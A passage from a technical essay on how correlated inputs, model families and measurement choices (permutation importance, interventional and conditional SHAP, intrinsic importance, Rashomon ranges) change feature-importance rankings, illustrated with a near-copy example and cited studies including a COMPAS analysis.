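When two inputs carry the same information, a dataset can determine the predictions very precisely without determining which input a model should use to make them. Each model family divides its reliance between the two inputs in its own way, and only some importance measures depend on that division.

### A table with a near-copy

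Take three inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$y=x_1+0.8\,x_3.$$

The input $x_2$ is a near-copy of $x_1$, with a correlation of 0.999, and $x_3$ is independent of both. With light penalties, the lasso gives coefficients close to (1, 0, 0.8), and ridge regression gives coefficients close to (0.5, 0.5, 0.8).

The penalties explain the difference. Splitting the weight between the copies halves ridge's penalty on them, from $1^2=1$ to $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. The lasso's penalty is 1 either way, so it favors $x_1$, which fits slightly better. In a noisy table, only chance makes one copy fit better than the other. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, cite earlier work in which the lasso kept one member of a correlated group at random and dropped most of the others.

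The lasso and ridge predictions differ by $0.5(x_1-x_2)$, which has a variance of 0.0005, compared with 1.64 for the outcome. The models would be indistinguishable on almost any test set, but the largest coefficient is on $x_1$ in the lasso and on $x_3$ in ridge.

### How forests and boosting divide the credit

A random forest behaves much like ridge here. The random draw of candidate inputs often leaves out one of the copies, and when both are available, the choice between them is random. Over hundreds of trees, each copy gets about half of their combined importance, so $x_3$ tends to rank first.

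Boosting is less predictable. Caraker and colleagues retrained XGBoost 50 times on the breast cancer table and found that the mean concavity of the cells and their mean number of concave points, which have a correlation of 0.96, swapped importance ranks in 42% of comparisons. In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that whichever correlated input the first trees happen to use keeps a small advantage in the errors that later trees fit, and that this advantage grows as more trees are added.

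To test this, they simulated 5,000 cases with 50 inputs in ten groups of five. Inputs in the same group had the same true effect. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the global SHAP rankings from 50 repeated runs, each on newly simulated data:

| Correlation within groups | Best of 30 tuned models | One model with about 15,000 trees | SHAP values averaged over 30 seeds |
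|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 |

The single models become less stable as the correlation rises, and the averaged ones don't. The proposed mechanism is less certain than this result. The very large model was already the least stable at a correlation of zero, where there are no copies to compete, and its test error was about 25 to 35% higher than that of the averaged models, so overfitting probably explains part of its instability. A simple case also counts against the mechanism. If an outcome depends equally on two correlated inputs and a small step removes part of the first one's effect, the remaining errors correlate slightly more with the second, so the next tree should be more likely to use the second input.

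Averaging helped much more on the breast cancer table, where Caraker and colleagues kept the training cases fixed and varied only the models. Stability rose from 0.376 for the best single model to about 0.86 with simple averaging over seeds and 0.925 with a deliberately varied set of models. An averaged ranking is repeatable but not necessarily closer to the truth. In the near-copy table, averaging boosted models would move their importances from something like the lasso's to something like ridge's. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy score assumes an equal split of importance within each group, which averaging tends to produce.

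### Measures that need impossible cases

The table below gives six importance measures for the lasso and ridge models, assuming normally distributed inputs. Conditional permutation replaces an input's value with one drawn from cases that have the same values for the other inputs, which preserves the correlations between inputs.

| Score | Lasso: $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Ridge: $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
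|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Global SHAP, interventional | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Global SHAP, conditional | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.00 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.28 |
| Leave-one-out importance | 0.00 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

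The first three measures rank $x_1$ first for the lasso and $x_3$ first for ridge. The last three give the two models nearly the same scores.

The two kinds of SHAP value differ only in the expected prediction $v(S)$:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

The interventional version keeps the known values and fills in the rest, $X_{\bar S}$, from cases drawn regardless of the known values. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the known values. For example, both models predict 2 for a case with $x_1=x_2=2$ and $x_3=0$. If only $x_1$ is known, the interventional version combines $x_1=2$ with values of $x_2$ from the whole table, which average 0, so the expected prediction is 2 for the lasso and 1 for ridge. The conditional version uses only cases with $x_1$ at 2, where $x_2$ is also about 2, so the expected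 prediction is about 2 for both models. The interventional SHAP values of the three inputs are (2, 0, 0) for the lasso and (1, 1, 0) for ridge, and the conditional ones are about (1, 1, 0) for both.

Any two models that agree on every combination of inputs that can occur also agree on every average of their predictions over those combinations. A measure computed from predictions can therefore differ between them only if it evaluates them on combinations that never occur, such as $x_1=2$ with $x_2=-2$, where the lasso predicts 2 and ridge predicts 0. Permutation importance and interventional SHAP values do this. Slopes do too, because changing $x_1$ alone, even slightly, moves off the line where the real cases lie.

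*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for models that agree only approximately. A small difference between two models' predictions on real data limits the difference between their conditional SHAP values, but not between their interventional ones. The near-copy table shows why. If $x_2$ were an exact copy, the coefficients (5, −4, 0.8) would give the same predictions as the lasso on every real case. So would larger offsetting coefficients such as (50, −49, 0.8), which means the interventional scores could grow without limit. Even at a correlation of 0.999, the first model's predictions differ from the lasso's by only 2% of the outcome's variance.

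Two models have similar interventional values if their predictions agree on recombined cases as well as real ones, where a recombined case takes a random subset of its values from one case and the rest from another. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) proves this for scores that give each input a share of the gap between a model's predictions for two groups of people. Test accuracy measures agreement on real cases only.

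### The case for each kind of SHAP value

The main argument for interventional values is that they describe the model itself. The lasso ignores $x_2$, so its interventional score for $x_2$ is zero. Its conditional score for $x_2$ is 0.40, the same as for $x_1$, although changing $x_2$ would never change a prediction. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) rejects the conditional version for this reason, arguing that it treats a correlation as a cause. The objection is strongest when someone will act on the explanation, as a rejected loan applicant might. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) calls for explanations that can tell near-equivalent models apart, and conditional values cannot distinguish the lasso from ridge.

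Conditional values suit the biologist in Chen and colleagues' example, who wants to know what the inputs reveal about the outcome. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise recommends conditional values for explaining the system behind the data and interventional values for explaining a model. It argues that impossible cases such as teenage grandmothers matter little when the aim is only to trace the model's behaviour, and that a regulator may even want to know how a deployed model treats unusual cases. When the aim is to explain the system, it argues, penalising a model for failing far from its training data makes no sense. If the analyst knows the causal relations between the inputs, the paper prefers a third version, which sets one input and lets the inputs it affects change with it.

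Credit for an unused input can also be useful. Suppose a model uses a person's job title ($x_1$), which almost determines their sex ($x_2$), but never uses sex itself. Conditional values would still give sex credit. This misdescribes the model's calculation, but it might help an auditor looking for indirect discrimination.

Miroshnikov and colleagues describe practical problems with both conditional and interventional values. Conditional expectations are hard to estimate with many inputs, because 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets $S$, so analysts use approximations whose errors become part of the score. Conditional values also split credit among similar inputs. With ten near-copies of $x_1$ instead of one, each would score about 0.07, far below $x_3$, even though together they matter more. Interventional values change when a bank retrains its model, which is awkward in the United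 States, where lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons.

To remedy all three, they score each group of dependent inputs as a single input. If the groups are independent of each other, the two kinds of SHAP value coincide. In the near-copy table, the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ then scores 0.80 and $x_3$ scores 0.64, for both the lasso and ridge and with either kind of SHAP value. This method doesn't rank the inputs within a group, which the data could not do anyway, and the analyst must decide how much dependence makes a group.

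### Forests and networks away from the data

In a linear model, an impossible case is harmless in one sense, because the model applies the same formula everywhere. Other model families have to extrapolate, and they do it differently. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied how this affects permutation importance, using a simulation with a known formula. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Five inputs have a coefficient of 1, and the others have 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Hooker and Mentch could vary the correlation between two of the inputs with a coefficient of 1.

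They trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units on 2,000 cases and repeated this 50 times. When the pair was uncorrelated, all three models ranked the ten inputs in the order of their true coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking did not change, but the forest and the network ranked the pair above the three other inputs with the same coefficient, and often above the input with a coefficient of 1.2.

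A second version lowered the pair's coefficients to 0.8. In small tables, any correlation lifted the pair above the inputs with a coefficient of 1. Adding cases removed this error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the pair's average rank, counted from the least important input, fell as the tables grew but never went below 5, whereas the coefficients imply an average of 4.

A simpler simulation with two inputs and 200 cases shows how the error arises. The outcome depends only on the first input, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so the cases lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling the second input scatters them over the whole square, including two corners with almost no training data. In those corners, a tree predicts the average of training cases from somewhere along the diagonal, and the cases it averages depend on where its splits happen to fall. Shuffling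 the irrelevant input therefore changes the forest's predictions, which makes that input appear important. With neural networks, predictions in those corners vary widely between training runs, and the size of this variation also counts as importance.

Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that avoid the empty corners, such as conditional permutation or retraining the model after removing or shuffling an input. In their simulation these measures gave all three families about the same order. They prove that, in a linear model, the measures that retrain after shuffling and conditional permutation all come to approximately

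$$2b_j^2\cdot\text{Var}(x_j\text{ given the other inputs}),$$

and leave-one-out importance to half of that. For $x_1$ in the near-copy table, the variance given the other inputs is only 0.002, which is why it scores zero. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that neither copy matters. Hooker and Mentch's answer is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together. Shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair raises the error by 2 in both models, against 1.28 for $x_3$.

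The choice also matters in real data on hourly bicycle hire with 14 inputs. Standard permutation importance ranked temperature high in a random forest, but when Hooker and Mentch shuffled its values and retrained the forest, temperature became one of the less important inputs. The data also include how warm the air feels, which probably replaces most of the lost information.

### Why importance can also fall with correlation

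Gregorutti and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite result. They consider two inputs with variance 1, a correlation of $c$ with each other and the same covariance $\tau$ with the outcome. The best linear model gives each a coefficient of $\tau/(1+c)$, so permutation importance is

$$2\Big(\frac{\tau}{1+c}\Big)^2.$$

With $\tau=0.7$, this falls from 0.98 for uncorrelated inputs to 0.27 at a correlation of 0.9. With $p$ such inputs the denominator becomes $1-c+pc$, so the scores fall faster in larger groups.

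Both results follow from the same formula, $2b_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$, but they differ in what stays fixed as the correlation rises. Hooker and Mentch hold the coefficients at 1, so each input's importance to the true function stays at 2/12, or 0.167, and any increase in a forest's score is an extrapolation error. Gregorutti and colleagues hold the covariance with the outcome fixed. As the two inputs share more information, each needs a smaller coefficient, so its importance to the true function falls.

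In their own simulations, the permutation importance of random forests followed the falling curve closely. This doesn't contradict Hooker and Mentch either, because an extrapolation error could be large enough to reorder ten inputs with similar coefficients and still be hard to see next to a fall from 0.98 to 0.27.

A fall of this size can reverse a ranking. In one of Gregorutti and colleagues' examples, two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and each has a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome, while four independent inputs each have a covariance of 0.6. The two correlated inputs are individually the most informative, but the formula gives each of them a score of 0.27 and each independent input 0.72. The researchers therefore recommend removing the least important input, retraining, and scoring the rest again. After one of the pair is removed, the other rises to 0.98 and takes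 first place. The method would also make ridge and the lasso agree in the near-copy table, since removing either copy leaves coefficients of about 1 and 0.8. It works well for choosing a small set of inputs. In a simulated classification task with 100 cases and 200 inputs, models with two inputs had an average error of 0.042 when the researchers rescored after each removal and 0.23 when they relied on the initial scores. The method doesn't identify the right copy, because which of the two remains is nearly random.

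### Keeping shuffled cases realistic

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer three ways to avoid impossible cases without retraining the model. The first is to predict an input from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. On the original scale, this can still create values outside the input's range, so they first convert each input's values to a normal distribution according to their rank, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the inputs have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after this conversion.

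The second method uses knockoffs, which are artificial inputs with the same correlations as the real ones, on the same bell-shaped scale. The third moves each input one small step at a time between neighbouring values and averages the squared changes in the prediction.

In a rerun of Hooker and Mentch's ten-input simulation, two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 each have a true score of 0.033 under conditional shuffling, which preserves the correlation, compared with 0.167 when the inputs are independent. Conditional shuffling gave scores close to the true values for the linear model and the network, but did so less reliably for the forest. The small-step method gave two scores. One was far from the true value, and the other was what the pair would score if it were uncorrelated with anything, which matches the coefficients.

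The true score of 0.033 puts two inputs with a coefficient of 1 below an input with a coefficient of 0.5, which scores about 0.044. Hooker and Mentch judged the forest against the coefficients, and by that standard the pair should tie with the other inputs of coefficient 1. The forest overrates the pair by either standard, but the pair's correct position depends on which standard suits the question. The rerun also gives less cause for concern about networks. With ordinary shuffling, the network's scores for the pair stayed close to those for independent inputs, and only the forest inflated the pair's scores. This network explained 99% of the variance in new cases and the forest 85%, so training a network well seems to remove much of the error.

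The failure is more dramatic in their Boston housing example, where it affects a linear model. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with a product term for every pair of the 13 inputs, and it explained 92% of the variance in held-out house prices. Ordinary permutation ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first. Shuffling that input raised the squared error by about 220, although the total variance of house prices is only 84. Conditional shuffling cut this increase to 0.72, and the property tax rate and access to motorways became the most important inputs, as they were in a neural network. The change barely affected the random forest, which ranked the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms highest. Extrapolation therefore explained only some of the disagreement between the model families.

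SHAP values had the same fault in the regression. In thousands of dollars, one house was worth 8.8 and the model predicted 6.0, but the tax rate alone had a SHAP value of 448. The algorithm computed this value by combining the house's tax rate with other houses' characteristics, and some of the resulting predictions were around −1,000. Products of inputs grow quickly outside the data, whereas a forest's predictions always stay within the range of its training outcomes.

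### Labels, probabilities and log-odds

Two classifiers that assign the same labels, like those in Thackshanaramana's study of 24 tables, can still predict different probabilities. Consider two logistic regressions with three independent yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and −1, with both values equally common. One predicts the log-odds $3s_1+2s_2+2s_3$ and the other $2s_1+2s_2+3s_3$. Both predict the positive label when at least two inputs are "yes", so they agree on all eight combinations. But $s_1$ ranks highest in the first model and $s_3$ in the second. When only $s_1$ is "yes", the first model predicts a 27% probability of the positive label and the second predicts 5%.

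The disagreement here is real because the models give different probabilities for ordinary cases, but a measure based only on labels would miss it. Permutation importance computed from the share of wrong labels gives every input 0.25 in both models if the labels are correct. Gregorutti and colleagues explain that this score changes only when shuffling an input flips the predicted class. They derive an alternative based on log-odds, which equals $2\,\text{Var}(f_j)$ for an additive logistic model and is 18 for the leading input here and 8 for the other two. They still consider the label-based version more relevant to classification, where what matters is the label.

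The output scale can change the ranking even for a single model. Suppose that 10% of patients have a rare finding that adds 6 to the log-odds of a disease, that half have a common symptom that adds 2, and that the log-odds are −1 for patients with neither. On the log-odds scale, global SHAP importance is 1.08 for the finding and 1.00 for the symptom. On the probability scale, it is 0.09 for the finding and 0.21 for the symptom. Because the probability cannot rise above 100%, much of the finding's large effect on the log-odds adds little to the probability. By default, common SHAP software explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds and random forests in probabilities, so a careless comparison of two tree models can mix the scales.

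*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) avoids this by explaining every model's predicted probability with the same SHAP algorithm and background data. It reports scores specific to one model family, such as coefficients and impurity gain, only as a supplement. It also gives each score a confidence interval from 2,000 resamples of the test cases. These intervals reflect variation from the choice of test cases but not from retraining the models, which is often larger.

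### SHAP algorithms that depend on the tree

Two algorithms that both claim to compute SHAP values can disagree about the same function. The original TreeSHAP algorithm is path-dependent, which means that when it reaches a split on an unknown input, it follows both branches and weights them by their numbers of training cases. The result depends on the order of the splits. Take two balanced yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and −1 with a correlation of 0.9, and the function $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$. Two trees can represent it exactly, one that splits on $x_1$ first and one that splits on $x_2$ first. For a case in which both inputs are 1, the SHAP values are:

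| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ at the top | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ at the top | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This happens because the case counts below a split on $x_1$ reflect how $x_2$ behaves at that value of $x_1$, while the counts at the top of the tree contain no information about $x_2$. The algorithm therefore accounts for the correlation when it is given $x_1$ but ignores it when it is given only $x_2$.

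*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees of this kind with nearly equal impurity measures, but the input with the most credit differs between them in a substantial share of cases. The paper also shows that path-dependent values do not approach either the interventional or the conditional ones, however large the table. In an example in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), two trees with identical leaves assign path-dependent values of opposite sign to the same input.

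Müller and colleagues found that sampling noise remains even when the model and the algorithm are both fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explained the same predictions repeatedly with different numbers of background cases. For one neural network on a diabetes table, with 25 background cases, between 0.6% and 24% of comparisons between two runs exceeded a set threshold for disagreement, depending on how the researchers chose the cases. The share was at most 1.7% with 50 background cases and zero with 100 or more. Even where the top three inputs changed, the numerical differences between runs were often tiny, because a small difference can reorder inputs that are nearly tied.

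Changing the explanation method altogether has a larger effect. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The same function as a network and as a tree

Comparisons between model families need an estimate of how much two scores differ when the models compute the same function. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) provides one. A network whose hidden units each bend once computes a function made of flat pieces joined together. The paper's method turns this network into a decision tree. The tree's splits determine which piece a case belongs to, and its leaves contain the linear formula for each piece. The splits use mixtures of inputs, so the tree looks very different from one in a random forest, but it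 computes the same function as the network.

Monke and colleagues then applied standard importance measures to each network and its tree. Two were global. Shapley effects divide the variation in a model's predictions among the inputs, and SAGE applies the Shapley rule to the model's error. On seven of the eight tables, the network's and the tree's scores differed by about 3 to 18% of their average size. On the eighth, a table of forest types, they differed by 321% for Shapley effects and 141% for SAGE.

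Explanations of single predictions were much less consistent. On regression tables, SHAP and LIME scores mostly differed by 2 to 58%. On classification tables they differed by 14 to 277%, and scores from a third method, BreakDown, differed by more than 200% on three tables. Monke and colleagues conclude that the measures depend on how a model is written. They add that the relative error looks large when only a few inputs have any weight, because the average score is then small.

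If the experiment used pruned trees, as seems likely, pruning would also explain some of the larger discrepancies, in keeping with the general rule about impossible cases. To save memory, Monke and colleagues remove from each tree every region that contains no training or test case. The pruned tree matches the network exactly on the real cases, but it has no valid path for a recombined case that falls in a removed region. LIME, SHAP and BreakDown all evaluate recombined cases, so they can give different results for two models that agree on all the data.

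Monke and colleagues also propose a score, the slope of the linear formula times the input's value, and call it the ground truth. On the same networks, its ranking agreed well with Shapley effects and SAGE on five tables, hardly at all on two, and was partly reversed on the forest table. The label is too strong, because an input that equals 1 in every case and has a slope of 5 would score 5 although it never changes a prediction. The global version also gives every region equal weight, however many cases it contains.

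The differences of 3 to 18% are more useful because they give a rough margin of error for global scores from small networks. In the near-copy table, $x_3$ scores 0.64 in the ridge model and each of the two copies scores 0.40, a gap well outside that margin. The two copies tie exactly, so error alone would decide their order.

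## Is there a ranking that belongs to the data and not to the model?

An importance score from one fitted model describes that model. Researchers have tried three ways to rank inputs for the data itself: defining importance without any fitted model, reporting the range of scores over all good models, and pooling many models into one ranking.

### Importance without a fitted model

Intrinsic importance compares the best possible predictor that uses an input with the best possible predictor that does not. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define it as

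$$\psi_j=R(f_{0,-j})-R(f_0).$$

Here $R$ is the expected error over the whole population, $f_0$ is the function with the smallest expected error, and $f_{0,-j}$ is the best function that ignores input $j$. With squared error, $f_0(x)$ is the average outcome of all cases with inputs $x$.

In the earlier example, $y=x_1+3x_2^2+4x_3x_4$ with independent inputs between −1 and 1, the intrinsic scores are 0.33 for $x_1$, 0.80 for $x_2$, and 1.78 for both $x_3$ and $x_4$. The last two have the same score because leaving out either one removes the whole interaction.

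With real data $f_0$ is unknown, so Williamson and colleagues estimate $\psi_j$ by computing leave-one-out importance with flexible models on cases left out of training, rotating the left-out part so that each case is tested once. Flexible models learn slowly, but small mistakes in the fitted function have little effect on the score. This is because $f_0$ has the smallest possible error, and near a minimum a small mistake in the function changes the error only by about the square of that mistake. The resulting confidence intervals are valid if the distance between the fitted function and the best one shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, among other conditions.

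Paillard and colleagues doubt that modern models meet this condition. At the slow rate they cite for large networks, two inputs are enough to violate it, and an analyst can't tell from the data whether a table is simple enough to be an exception.

Even the true intrinsic ranking depends on the error measure. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size. Knowing a person's group explains 12% of the variance in the outcome, but it doesn't improve classification accuracy, because the best guess is "healthy" in both groups. An input can therefore rank high by explained variance and last by accuracy.

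The ranking also depends on the population. If the four inputs in the example range from 0 to 1 instead, the intrinsic scores are 0.08 for $x_1$, 0.80 for $x_2$, and 0.44 for $x_3$ and $x_4$. $x_2$ now comes first, even though the formula is the same.

### The gap between a fitted model and the ideal

Leave-one-out importance has the same form as intrinsic importance, with fitted models in place of ideal ones. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, give an exact expression for the difference between them. With squared error, the error of any model exceeds the best possible error by the mean squared distance between its predictions and the ideal ones. Applying this to the full model $f$ and the reduced model $f_{-j}$, and subtracting, gives

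$$\text{LOCO}_j-\psi_j=\lVert f_{-j}-f_{0,-j}\rVert^2-\lVert f-f_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the mean squared distance over the population. Each model is compared with its own ideal, so the reduced model answers only for what it could have learned from the remaining inputs.

The best linear model for the four-input example is $1+x_1$. It misses both the curve and the interaction, so its squared distance from $f_0$ is $0.80+1.78=2.58$. Without $x_2$, the best linear model is still $1+x_1$, but the ideal function no longer contains the curve, so the distance falls to 1.78. The gap for $x_2$ is $1.78-2.58=-0.80$, which equals the linear model's score of 0 minus the intrinsic score of 0.80.

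| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced linear model, distance from its ideal | 2.58 | 1.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Full linear model, distance from its ideal | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Gap | 0 | −0.80 | −1.78 | −1.78 |
| Leave-one-out importance | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intrinsic importance | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

The score for $x_1$ is exact, although the model fails to explain 89% of the variance. Removing $x_1$ doesn't change what else the model misses, so the two distances cancel. The second row is also the same for every input, so the full model's error shifts all the scores equally and cannot change their order. The order goes wrong only when the reduced models fall short of their ideals by different amounts. Comparing the full model's test error with a competitor's doesn't show whether they do.

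The gap can also be positive. Let $y=x_1$ with $x_1$ between −1 and 1, and let a second column hold $x_1^3$. The second column determines the first, so the intrinsic importance of $x_1$ is zero. A linear model without $x_1$ can only fit a multiple of $x_1^3$, which leaves an error of 0.053, or 16% of the variance. A more flexible model could learn the cube root and predict $y$ exactly.

Zhao and Williamson measured such gaps on 200 simulated tables, each with 1,000 cases and 60 independent inputs. Only two inputs affected the yes-or-no outcome, with equal and opposite effects on the log-odds, and each had an intrinsic importance of 0.071. They compared the estimate of Williamson and colleagues with a faster method that trains 500 small models on random subsets of the rows and columns. The faster method scores an input by comparing the average prediction of all the small models with the average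 prediction of those trained without that input.

| Learner | Small models: average estimate | 95% intervals that contain 0.071 | Retraining: average estimate | 95% intervals that contain 0.071 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.069 | 92% | 0.072 | 88% |
| Linear regression | 0.059 | 58.5% | 0.062 | 90% |
| Random forest | 0.054 | 8% | 0.059 | 57.5% |
| Weakest random forest | 0.036 | 0% | | |

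Logistic regression has the same form as the simulated outcome, and both of its estimates are close to the truth. The other learners underestimate the input's importance with either method. The linear model's intervals under retraining contain the true value mostly because they are about twice as wide as those of logistic regression. So although the definition of intrinsic importance involves no model, an estimate of it still has the weaknesses of the learner used to compute it. The simulation measures errors in scores but not in rankings, because the two relevant inputs tie and a learner that understates both equally would not change their order.

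### Copies need groups

Like leave-one-out importance, intrinsic importance is zero for each of two identical columns. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) raises this as an objection to leave-one-out methods in general. Removing the copies together solves the problem here too. In the near-copy table, where $y=x_1+0.8x_3$ and $x_2$ nearly duplicates $x_1$, the pair has intrinsic importance 1 and $x_3$ has 0.64.

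Applying the Shapley rule to the best achievable error gives each copy about 0.5 and ranks $x_3$ first. $x_3$ also ranks first when the features are scored one at a time, but the copies then score near zero. None of these scores involves a fitted model, yet they differ on whether the information in the pair matters more than $x_3$. The analyst has to decide whether to rank the columns or the information they share.

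Removing more inputs can never improve the best prediction, so a group's score cannot fall as it gains members, and a ranking of groups favours large ones. Overlapping groups are harder still to separate. In a second simulation, Zhao and Williamson placed 800 inputs in 14 groups. Three groups contained relevant inputs, many of which they shared. Both methods found all three groups in each of 500 runs, but the small-model method gave them the same score because leaving out any one of them always left the same small models.

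They also analysed 611 HIV viruses, using about 800 inputs describing each virus's outer protein to predict whether an antibody called VRC01 neutralises it. Both methods ranked the same three groups of sites among the highest: those where the antibody binds, those where the virus binds to human cells, and those exposed on the protein's surface. The methods differed more on single sites, where many of the retraining method's intervals included zero. Both used logistic regression with a lasso penalty, so their agreement is not evidence that a forest or a network would rank the same groups highly.

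### The range over all good models

Fisher and colleagues give up on a single score and report how much it can vary among good models. They choose a class of models $\mathcal F$, a reference model and a margin $\varepsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the reference model. Model class reliance is the smallest and the largest permutation importance in that set:

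$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}MR(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}MR(f)\Big],$$

where $MR(f)$ is the ratio form of permutation importance. If the upper bound is low, no good model in the class relies much on the input. If the lower bound is high, every good model does.

Their main application concerns COMPAS, the commercial risk score that gave its name to the table of criminal records discussed earlier. Its formula is secret, and critics feared that it relied on race. Fisher and colleagues tried to predict the score itself for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with Gaussian kernel models. They used 500 cases to define the model class, train the reference model and set the margin at 10% of that model's cross-validated error. They used the other 2,873 to measure reliance.

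| Inputs shuffled together | Reference model | Error ratio after retraining without them | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior convictions and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.87 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the error of any good kernel model in this class by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three inputs raises it by at least 77%. Those three therefore rank higher in every good model, though the ranges overlap slightly after allowing for sampling error.

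Two things weaken the conclusion about COMPAS itself. It assumes that the class contains a good model that relies on each group of inputs as much as the secret formula does, which nobody can verify. Prior convictions may also partly stand in for race, because arrest rates differ between racial groups. Fisher and colleagues discuss both points and add that the upper bound of 3.61 comes from the limit on the complexity of the kernel models, so the true reliance on age and criminal history could be higher.

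### What the margin decides

The width of the range depends on the margin, and the four-input example shows how. Suppose the outcome again contains noise with a variance of 25, and let the class contain every possible function. With independent inputs and squared error, the permutation importance of a model, measured as a difference, increases in proportion to how strongly its predictions follow the part of the true function that involves the input. It follows that the range for input $j$ is

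$$2\big(\psi_j\pm\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\psi_j}\big),$$

where $\psi_j$ is the intrinsic importance. For a margin of 1% of the best squared error, $\varepsilon=0.25$:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ and $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance for the true function | 0.67 | 1.60 | 3.56 |
| Lowest among good models | 0.09 | 0.71 | 2.22 |
| Highest among good models | 1.24 | 2.49 | 4.89 |

The lower bound is above zero only if the intrinsic importance exceeds the margin, since otherwise the best model without the input would itself count as good. With the 10% margin that Fisher and colleagues used for COMPAS, $\varepsilon$ would be 2.5, more than the intrinsic importance of any single input here, so each of the four inputs would be dispensable. In this table, that margin equals 86% of all the variance that any model could explain. A percentage margin admits more models as the outcome gets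 noisier.

The range also covers only the models in the class. A class may combine several forms, such as all linear models and all small trees, but computing the bounds is difficult. Fisher and colleagues give methods for linear and kernel models, and they describe computing the bounds for neural networks as an open problem.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) compared logistic regressions with decision trees that split on at most four inputs. Both predicted reoffending within two years from six yes-or-no inputs, using data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County. Prior criminal history ranked highest in both classes of model. Among the four inputs the paper examined most closely, sex ranked last in the logistic regressions but above age in the trees. Some of this reversal may come from the measure of error, which was logistic loss for the regressions and the share of wrong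 predictions for the trees.

### Keeping the importances together

A separate range for each input doesn't show how the importance of one input varies with that of another. Dong and Rudin represent each good model as a point whose coordinates are the importances of all the inputs, and call the set of points a variable importance cloud. Among their logistic regressions, the reliance ratio for prior history could reach about 1.13. In the models that relied most on race, with a ratio close to 1.05, the ratio for prior history was only between 1.025 and 1.075, because each input can partly replace the other.

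Importance clouds and ranges are both computed from a fixed dataset, but the set of good models can change sharply when the cases in it change. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 resamples from one simulated dataset of 124 cases and found every good small decision tree for each resample. The number of good trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. For one relevant input, importance across the good trees ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that good models can do without the input, and the second suggests that they all need it.

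Their Rashomon importance distribution combines both sources of variation:

1. Draw many resamples of the table.
2. Find all the good models for each resample and measure the importance of an input in each model.
3. Work out, for each resample, what share of its good models falls below any given importance.
4. Average these shares over the resamples, so that each resample counts equally however many good models it has.

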